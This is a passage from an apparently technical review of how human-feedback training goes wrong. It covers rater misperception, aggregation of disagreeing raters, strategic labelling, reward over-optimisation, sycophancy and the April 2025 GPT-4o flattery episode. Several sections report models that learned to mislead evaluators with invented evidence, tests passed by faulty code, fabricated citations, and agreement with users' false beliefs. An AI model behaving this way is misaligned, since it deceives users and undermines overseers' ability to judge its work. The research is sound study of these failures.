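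Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study with people, recruiting 259 participants and analysing data from 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster and a more cautious way of driving the same route, both legal. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

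The study gives moderate evidence that expectations about a system influence labels. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and a video of a crash may have made people think about danger in general as well as about this car. The written comments reduce the second concern, because participants who had seen the crash wrote less favourably about the car's own abilities. The study didn't train a policy on the labels, so it doesn't show whether correcting raters' beliefs would improve a policy.

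The paper recommends telling raters about known limitations and showing them typical behaviour of the current policy before they label. It warns that the samples must be representative, since a developer could steer the labels by choosing flattering ones. Showing typical behaviour would also bring raters a little closer to the ideal rater who knows the policy, at least if the samples included the behaviour missing from the log.

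### How well this describes language models

Tool use fits the theory best. A model that browses the web, runs commands and edits files takes many steps, while its user often sees only the final message. Lang and colleagues start from such a case, in which ChatGPT users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the pages the model read. The developer can usually store both the full record and what appeared on the user's screen, which meets one requirement of the belief-based methods. The other requirement, knowing what users believed about the parts they didn't see, is much harder to meet.

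A rater given a long log could see everything the model did but doesn't have time to read it all. The observation is then whatever the rater read, so it can differ between raters of the same log. The equation linking approval to overestimation and underestimation still holds. But standard training no longer recovers average approval exactly, because averaging the choices of raters who noticed different things isn't the same as applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their average score. The developer also doesn't know which lines each rater read.

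The third case is text that a rater reads in full but can't check. Suppose two answers are identical except that one cites a real study and the other an invented one, and the rater thinks either citation has an 80% chance of being real. Both answers get the same approval, so the labels don't train the policy to prefer the real citation. If an invented study can support the answer's claim more neatly than any real one, inventing it earns more approval. The formal model allows for this, since the rater's belief can be any probability distribution. But it doesn't predict how a change of wording will affect that belief, which is what a developer would most need to know.

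Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater observes depends only on the state of the world. They set aside systems that tell people how well things went, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and assures the owner that they are growing. Language models do this all the time, because the final message is often both part of the work and the model's own account of it. A developer could treat the message as part of the state, but the rater's belief would then have to include how far to trust it.

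Raters make some errors even when they see and understand the whole conversation. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from misprediction, in which people misjudge what will happen after they act on an answer. A shopper might give a good rating to a recommendation that sounds helpful, then find out a week later that the product doesn't do what they need. A fuller record of the conversation wouldn't prevent this error, because the missing evidence only appears after the conversation ends.

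The paper's experiments use tasks a few steps long and a simulated rater, so they don't show that real training has these effects. Lang and colleagues point to other experiments, in which language models trained on people's judgements learned to mislead those people. It is less clear how much of this comes from missing information and how much from lack of time or expertise.

What a developer can do depends on whether raters can't see what the model did or can't understand it. For tool use, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on the visible output with a few expensive ones based on the full record. Even a few of these could distinguish between goals that would produce the same cheap ratings. They also suggest letting raters question the model about what it did, which helps only if the answers are reliable. But if a rater can't tell whether a medical claim is true,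 a fuller record of how the model wrote it may not help, and the developer needs someone who can check the claim.

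## Raters who disagree or misreport

Preference datasets usually combine labels from many people, who may want different things even if they all see and understand everything the model did. A rater who realises that labels will shape the model may also misreport their preferences.

### Hidden context and Borda count

Suppose a company asks high-school students which answers they prefer from its college-admissions chatbot. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. If 80% of the students come from richer families and would rather read about something else, the reward model learns to score answers lower when they mention the grant. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a similar example to introduce hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Here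 the hidden context is the students' family income, but it can also be the instructions a rater followed or the rater's mood that day.

With hidden context, an output's value varies between raters, but the learner receives only the overall rate at which raters pick one output over another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in this setting a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of winning against the others. The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited and that raters compare every pair equally often. The result holds because, at the best fit, each output's average predicted win rate matches its actual one, so outputs that win more often get higher scores.

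Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. Everyone always picks the answer they prefer.

| Answer | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by a majority, but B has the higher Borda score. With C's score fixed at 0, the fitted reward is about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will pick B over A 58% of the time, but they actually pick A 60% of the time. If the starting model gives each answer equally often, training with τ = 0.1 makes it give B more than 95% of the time. Uneven attention can cause a similar reversal, but these raters are all perfectly attentive.

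Hidden context does little harm if it only adds random variation to each output's value, independently and with the same distribution for every output. Under a mild condition on that distribution, the fit still ranks outputs by their average value. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context affects some outputs differently from others, as income does with answers about the grant.

### Undefined goals and lost information

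Whether B is the wrong answer depends on what the developer wants for the group. B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Until the developer chooses a rule for combining people's preferences, the group has no true value to estimate from labels, even if each person has a settled goal. More data can't solve this problem, because choosing a rule means deciding how much each person's preferences count.

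Once the developer has chosen a rule, the goal θ has a definite meaning, and the remaining question is whether the labels carry enough information to apply it. For pooled labels, the answer varies:

| Rule | Best answer in the example | Can unlimited pooled comparisons identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most head-to-head majorities | A | Yes |
| Highest Borda score | B | Yes |
| Most first choices | A | Not in general |
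| Highest average value | A or B, depending on how strong the preferences are | Not in general |

In this example, standard training learns exactly the right goal for a developer who wants the Borda winner. A developer who wants the majority winner needs a different fitting method but not different labels, because they could compute that winner from the same pooled win rates.

First choices are harder to recover. If one rater ranks the answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A. The pooled labels are therefore identical in the two cases, even though the raters' first choices differ. Recording who gave each label would solve this, because the learner could reconstruct each rater's ranking.

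Average value also depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone values B at 3 and C at 2, and the 40% group values A at 0. If the 60% group values A at 10, A has the highest average value, 6. If they value A at 4 instead, A averages 2.4 and B is highest at 3. Each person's ranking is the same in both cases, so the labels are target-blind for these two goals and the two-world bound applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons.

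Judged by average value, Borda count tends to give too little weight to strong preferences. Suppose 80% of students are richer, and reading about the Pell Grant is worth −1 to each of them and 20 to each poorer student. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 per student on average, but 80% of labels go against it. This tendency can also protect people, since it stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result.

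Knowing who gave each label would help the learner measure how strong each rater's preferences are only if raters sometimes pick the answer they like less. Even then, the learner can't tell a careless rater with strong preferences from a careful rater with weak ones.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a distribution of possible values instead of a single score. One version uses a normal distribution, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. The model predicts a label by computing the probability that a value drawn for one output exceeds a value drawn independently for the other.

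They tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts revealed which standard the raters had used, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into causing harm.

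| Reward model | Standard used for labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches labels on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten values, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer near the bottom of its distribution, which penalises answers that one standard favours and the other rejects. Scoring answers by the average of the distribution did worse than learning a single score. The method also detected the conflict without data on which standard each label followed. In the version that used normal distributions, differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in learned value when the labels mixed both standards, compared with 89% for helpfulness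 alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

In the example with A, B and C, a learned distribution can fit all three win rates exactly by ranking A first 60% of the time and last 40% of the time. This reveals a disagreement about A that a single score would hide. But the labels don't determine how far above or below B and C it should be, so A's average value remains unknown. The distribution also doesn't identify which people prefer A.

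The method can also misrepresent what people disagree about. Suppose half of raters want the model to answer a question and half want it to refuse, but everyone prefers a polite refusal to a rude one. Because the method draws each response's value independently, it can fit these choices only if the answer's value varies widely and the polite refusal's value always exceeds the rude one's. A developer who ranks responses by the 1st percentile of their values will then favour refusing, even if the people who want an answer need it badly and the others hardly care. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true distribution of values.

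### Why no method is both honest and efficient

Raters can also exploit the way a method combines their labels. In the example with A, B and C, the 60% group prefers A, but standard training favours B. If everyone in this group falsely reports preferring C to B, B's score falls to 0.8 and C's rises to 1.0, so A wins with 1.2. A would still win if only slightly more than a third of the group misreported this way.

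A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by labelling according to false preferences than by labelling honestly, whatever the other raters do. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study k raters who each have their own reward function and care about what the trained policy does. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across raters, and a policy's suboptimality is how far its average value falls short of that maximum.

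In one example from the literature, the first rater cares only about one feature of an answer, say brevity, and the second only about another, say citations. One answer scores 1/2 on both, and the other scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on citations. With honest labels, a method that maximises average reward picks the balanced answer. If the first rater pretends to dislike citations as much as they like brevity, the method picks the brief answer. The first rater's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the average true reward falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

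Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method has worst-case expected suboptimality of at least

(k − 1)/k,

in cases where the best possible average value is about 1. The bound is 0.5 for 2 raters and 0.975 for 40, and unlimited labels don't lower it. The proof turns preference training into an election:

1. Take any election with k voters and at least three candidates. Create one prompt, with one possible answer for each candidate and one rater for each voter.
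2. Let each rater value their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and all the others at almost 0, in the same order as the voter's ranking.
3. Train a policy and elect the candidate that matches its answer. If raters can't gain by misreporting, neither can voters.
4. Apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory. It implies that a strategyproof voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates must be a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite.
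5. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite has an average value of 1/k, while the other answer has an average of almost 1. The gap is almost (k − 1)/k.

A rule that can elect only two candidates is no better, because everyone might prefer a third. A related theorem extends the argument to methods that choose at random.

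The raters in step 5 almost agree, and an ordinary method would easily find the answer that suits nearly everyone. A strategyproof method can miss that answer because it has to ignore all but one rater to remove every incentive to lie. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't imply that typical groups of raters would lose as much.

### A median that resists manipulation

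A method can do better when preferences have more structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that a policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently. Their method fits a separate reward to each rater's labels and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

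Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three raters give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 3, both the mean and the median are 2. If the third rater reports 30 instead, the mean rises to 11 but the median stays at 2. When each rater's weights are known exactly, no rater can gain by lying. When they are estimated from n labels per rater over d features, estimation error leaves a possible gain that shrinks roughly as √(d/n). This bound requires every rater's comparisons to cover all the features that different policies might produce, because a lie could move training towards any of those policies.

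Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the policy with the highest average value as the numbers of raters and labels grow. Their proof assumes that the median weight approaches the mean weight as the number of raters grows, which is true for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. In the Pell Grant example, students' median value for the information is −1 and the mean is 3.2, so the method would leave the information out however many students gave labels. This error doesn't affect the protection against lying, but the claim about average value needs an extra assumption, such as a symmetric distribution of weights.

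*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for weaker protection. Its method limits how much a group can gain by manipulation, and the limit depends on the group's true share of the population.

### Pooled training rewards exaggeration

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a rater can manipulate standard training without lying about which answer is better. They modelled training on pooled labels from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model. They assumed that each rater's share of the labels is the same for every comparison, and that people will use the trained model on the same mix of questions as in training. Under these assumptions, a rater always gains by labelling as though their preferences were stronger than they are.

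Suppose ten raters label the same pair of answers equally often, and one of them prefers A to B by 1. If this rater labels honestly, they pick A 73% of the time. If they act as though the gap were 3, they pick A 95% of the time, which raises the pooled share for A by about 2.2 percentage points. A model that reproduces the pooled share then gives A more often. Exaggerating more raises the share further, so the rater does best by picking A every time.

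A rater can gain extra influence without meaning to. Someone who checks each pair carefully and always picks the better answer produces the same labels as someone who deliberately exaggerates, so raters who care equally about an answer can have unequal influence.

If all raters are perfectly consistent, none can exaggerate further. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is strategyproof in this case. On average, the model serves each person as well as a model that picks a rater at random for each question and gives that rater's preferred answer.

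The raters who lied about C were also perfectly consistent, but their answers were used in a different kind of training. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that reproduces raters' pooled choices, as in the earlier single-pair example with τ = 1. In the example with A, B and C, the developer instead pushes the policy towards the answer with the highest score, so raters have a reason to change which answer scores highest, even by lying about a comparison that doesn't involve their favourite.

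Following randomly chosen raters can also lower the average benefit. In the Pell Grant example, the model would mention the grant only 20% of the time, although mentioning it has the higher average value. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the average benefit can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. The loss was limited in their four datasets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers would still have been worse off than with a model that chose at random. These calculations used preferences fitted to people's choices, so they don't measure how often people exaggerate.

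### Whether raters try to steer the model

There is little direct evidence that paid raters distort their labels to influence a model. The closest evidence comes from a different task, the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using this game.

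According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, people who thought they were training an AI were more likely to seek a fair share, even when this cost them money. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts of $1 to $6. The change in behaviour persisted after participants learned that their decisions no longer trained the AI.

These studies are good evidence that people sometimes change their choices to teach a machine, but much weaker evidence about raters who follow an employer's instructions and may never use the finished model. One rater among 40 also has limited influence. The motive to manipulate is probably stronger on contested political questions, or when a company or campaign can submit feedback through a public website.

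Even telling people about training could affect the data. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out that asking people for consent may change how they behave, and that those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

The evidence for careless or unstable labels is stronger. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't reflect a real preference, because people answer questions they have no opinion on or form an opinion on the spot. In two preference datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that inconsistency isn't just random error, although the removed raters may also have held different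 views from the rest.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that an employer can monitor hired raters, while ordinary chatbot users have no incentive or duty to judge consistently. They model a careless user as someone who sometimes picks an answer at random. As in Xing's model, the labels alone don't show whether a user was inattentive or had only a weak preference, so Cai and Li show users answers from a stronger and a weaker model. They use the known rate at which people prefer the stronger model, which experts could estimate from a few dozen comparisons, to judge which users seem attentive, and keep those users' labels. But a user who likes the weaker model's style will look careless, so the filter can remove real disagreement along with careless labels.

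Raters' instructions also have a large effect. In the jailbreak test, switching the standard from harmlessness to helpfulness raised the reward model's preference for harmful answers from 3.7% to 52.4%. But shared instructions don't guarantee agreement. When GPT-3.5 followed instructions modelled on those given to the raters, it matched their labels only 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the raters. The disagreement could reflect carelessness, different readings of the instructions or real differences in taste.

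Paying raters could encourage honesty if the payments are designed well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to payment schemes that can elicit truthful opinions when nobody has a correct answer to check against. Some of these pay people when their answers agree. But a simple bonus for agreement makes it profitable for a rater with unusual preferences to copy the majority, if they know what most others will choose. The developer would then see more agreement between raters while learning less about what that rater wants.

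## What a policy learns when it is optimised against rater errors

A rater error that affects one answer in fifty is a small problem while the model's answers stay the same. But training shifts the model towards answers that raters overrate.

### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose the starting model gives honest answers 98% of the time and misleading ones 2%. Raters give an honest answer an approval score of 1, which is also its true value. They give a misleading answer a 3 because it sounds more complete, but its true value is 0. The reward model learns both scores exactly. By the reweighting formula, training multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by e^(2/τ), where 2 is the gap in approval and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

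| τ | Misleading answers | Average approval | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 13% | 1.26 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 2.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2.97 | 0.02 |

Misleading answers become the majority once τ falls below 0.51. Their being rare at the start gives little protection, since the threshold would still be 0.14 if only one answer in a million had initially been misleading.

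Developers can also optimise without further training by using best-of-n sampling, where they sample n answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Here, this returns a misleading answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens 28% of the time with 16 answers and 87% with 100.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. Take any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't show. Training changes the share of answers that show it by

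p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting share, m₁ is the average of exp(r/τ) over the answers that show the behaviour, m₀ is the same average over the other answers, and Z is the average over all of them. With τ = 1, the example gives an increase of 11 percentage points, from 2% to 13%.

These averages depend heavily on the highest scores, so the direction of the change can reverse as training gets stronger. For example, honest answers might still score 1, while nine in ten misleading answers score 0 because raters recognise them as misleading, and the tenth scores 5. Misleading answers would then score only 0.5 on average. Very light training, with τ = 5, reduces their share from 2% to 1.9%. With τ = 1 the share is 11%, and with τ = 0.5 it is 86%. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would see an improvement and could easily expect more training to bring further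 improvement.

### The over-optimisation curve

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human labels to trace the effect would have been expensive, so the team replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its scores as the true value, or "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels and optimised language models against these smaller models.

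As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score continued to climb. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) under the first formula and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

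Larger reward models and more labels both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Ordinary noise can explain part of the gap between the two scores. If a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the real gain from choosing high-scoring answers is half the predicted gain. But this kind of noise never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

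The curve fitted to reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training didn't stop the gold measure from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

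The 2022 experiments contain no rater error because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Their curve measures the damage from a reward model that copies its raters imperfectly. Mistakes by the raters themselves would add to that damage.

But rater error can produce a curve of the same shape. Suppose the starting model gives useless answers 78% of the time, good ones 20% and misleading ones 2%. Raters give these answers approval scores of 0, 1 and 3, but their true values are 0, 1 and 0. As τ falls, the average true value rises from 0.20 to 0.27 at τ = 2 and 0.32 at τ = 1, then drops to 0.14 at τ = 0.5. The reward model in this example predicts approval perfectly. So we can't tell from the shape of the curve alone whether the raters or the reward model made the mistakes.

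### Testing trained models on people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model with RLHF affects its human evaluators. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

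The team trained two question-answering models, one with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Evaluators mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with one evaluator's judgement almost as strongly as a second evaluator's judgement did (0.59 against 0.63).

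The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned a bonus for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
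|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Reduced effort doesn't explain why the evaluators made more mistakes, since they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

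As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models did become more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than optimisation by itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and found another likely cause (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They report that the training code cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the passages. The trained model could therefore rarely know the right answer, and the reward model could judge an argument only by how plausible it sounded. When they reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

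They then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages for both networks. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result.

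Wen's team told the critics that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. That is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that hasn't seen the passage, but a weaker one of hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, because a model that can't find the right answer can only improve by arguing better for whichever answer it gives.

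The human evaluations are still good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens when a model has the information it needs. The programming result may be more robust, since the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics didn't rerun that experiment.

### Sycophancy

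Sycophancy is probably the best-documented rater error that training amplifies. A 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The study also had people judge deceptive answers, but Wen and colleagues point out that the researchers had prompted the model to deceive in that part, so the preference analysis is the stronger evidence about ordinary training.

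Raters might favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the second cause should be strongest when users label answers to their own questions, and that such labelling should therefore produce more sycophantic models.

When a user states a false belief, the reward model learns whether to favour agreement from comparisons between an answer that agrees and one that corrects the user. If a Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, agreeing answers score higher on average whenever the average log-odds in these comparisons favour agreement. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The average log-odds are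 then about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the team took factual questions and added a mistaken belief to each, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

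The team then applied best-of-n sampling to ordinary answers from a language model. Sycophancy increased with n on the questions where agreement earned a higher reward, but decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. Optimising against these reward models makes a model more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. Across all the questions, a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its supervised starting model.

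Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to training that would prevent sycophancy from increasing. It subtracts τ · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, if that amount is positive. In the opening example, the penalty for misleading answers is exactly 2, which keeps their share at 2%. The developer would need a way to detect both the user's false belief and the model's agreement with it, which is information about the goal that the preference labels did not provide. They haven't tested this correction in training.

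### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account described several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the sycophancy together. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI says one of these changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which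 had been holding sycophancy in check".

This is consistent with a change in how the reward signals are weighted. Suppose the main reward takes 2 points off a flattering answer and the new signal adds 1. The flattering answer is still 1 point behind, so training makes it rarer. If the developer then halves the weight of the main reward and doubles that of the new signal, the flattering answer leads by 1 point and training makes it more common, even though neither signal has become less accurate and users' tastes haven't changed.

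The checks before release shared some weaknesses with the training signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. If users like being flattered, these tests will favour the flattering version, whereas the testers who noticed something wrong were judging the model by a different standard.

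The episode is valuable evidence because it happened unintentionally in a product with a very large number of users. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, since OpenAI changed several things at once, and OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. Users rating their own chats also differ from hired raters, who have no personal stake in whether the model agrees with them.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

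The KL penalty, the usual defence against all of this, limits how far a rare behaviour can spread. In the opening example, raising misleading answers from 2% to 5% takes a KL divergence of 0.016 nats, and raising them to 53% takes 1.38. Capping the divergence at 0.016 nats would guarantee that misleading answers stayed at or below 5%, but it would also prevent a good behaviour that started at 2% from rising above 5%. By comparison, best-of-16 sampling, a fairly mild form of optimisation, can reach a divergence of up to 1.8 nats.

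The penalty limits how much the policy changes, whether the changes are good or bad. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. At any KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with the penalty as without it, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings. Stopping at the right point requires a measure of true value, so a developer with only raters' labels can't tell when true value has peaked.

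Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some cases even a very strict penalty gives no protection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the reward as true value plus an error and ask how often the starting model's outputs have extreme errors. The errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

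Suppose the chance that an output scores above x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed. If a policy raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, its average score rises by about 15 and its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the chance of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

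Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change it, so almost all of the apparent gain is error. They don't prove that training would find such a policy, and they think a fixed KL penalty would more likely lead to a large divergence along with the large reward. Bounding the reward rules out this problem but can create another if the true stakes are unbounded, as when a trading system must account for rare, huge losses.

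With light tails, the result depends on whether the error is independent of true value. If it is, the exponential weight splits into two factors:

exp((V + X)/τ) = exp(V/τ) · exp(X/τ),

where V is true value and X is the error. Training then raises V exactly as it would with a perfect reward. Much of the measured gain may still be error, but true value never falls, and Kwa and colleagues prove that it grows without limit as the penalty shrinks if V itself has no upper limit.

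Most of the rater errors in earlier sections aren't independent of true value. Raters overrate misleading answers because these hide something bad, so in the opening example the error is 3 when true value is 0, and 0 when true value is 1. All the scores are bounded, so the errors have no heavy tails, yet training still drives true value almost to zero.

Optimising the reward can fail to raise true value even when the errors average zero at each level of quality. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact for unusually good and unusually bad outputs, but has large random errors for ordinary ones. Almost all outputs with extremely high scores are then ordinary ones with large positive errors, so their average true value approaches the overall average.

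Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the other's scores for random text. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If 1% of a policy's outputs were the highest-scoring text they found, its average reward would rise by only 0.026, despite a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Current reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, although the search couldn't cover every possible text. If so, the fall in Gao's gold scores probably came from errors that depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

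### Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs

Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting fresh labels on the current policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, refitting the reward model each time, the final gold score is β · d · log k higher than with a single round. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. They didn't test this, and the estimate assumes that every refitted model is as good as the first.

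Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated rounds can make matters worse. They model the process as a Stackelberg game with the policy as leader and the reward model, refitted to data that include the policy's outputs, as follower. A policy that took this into account would maximise not just the current reward r but

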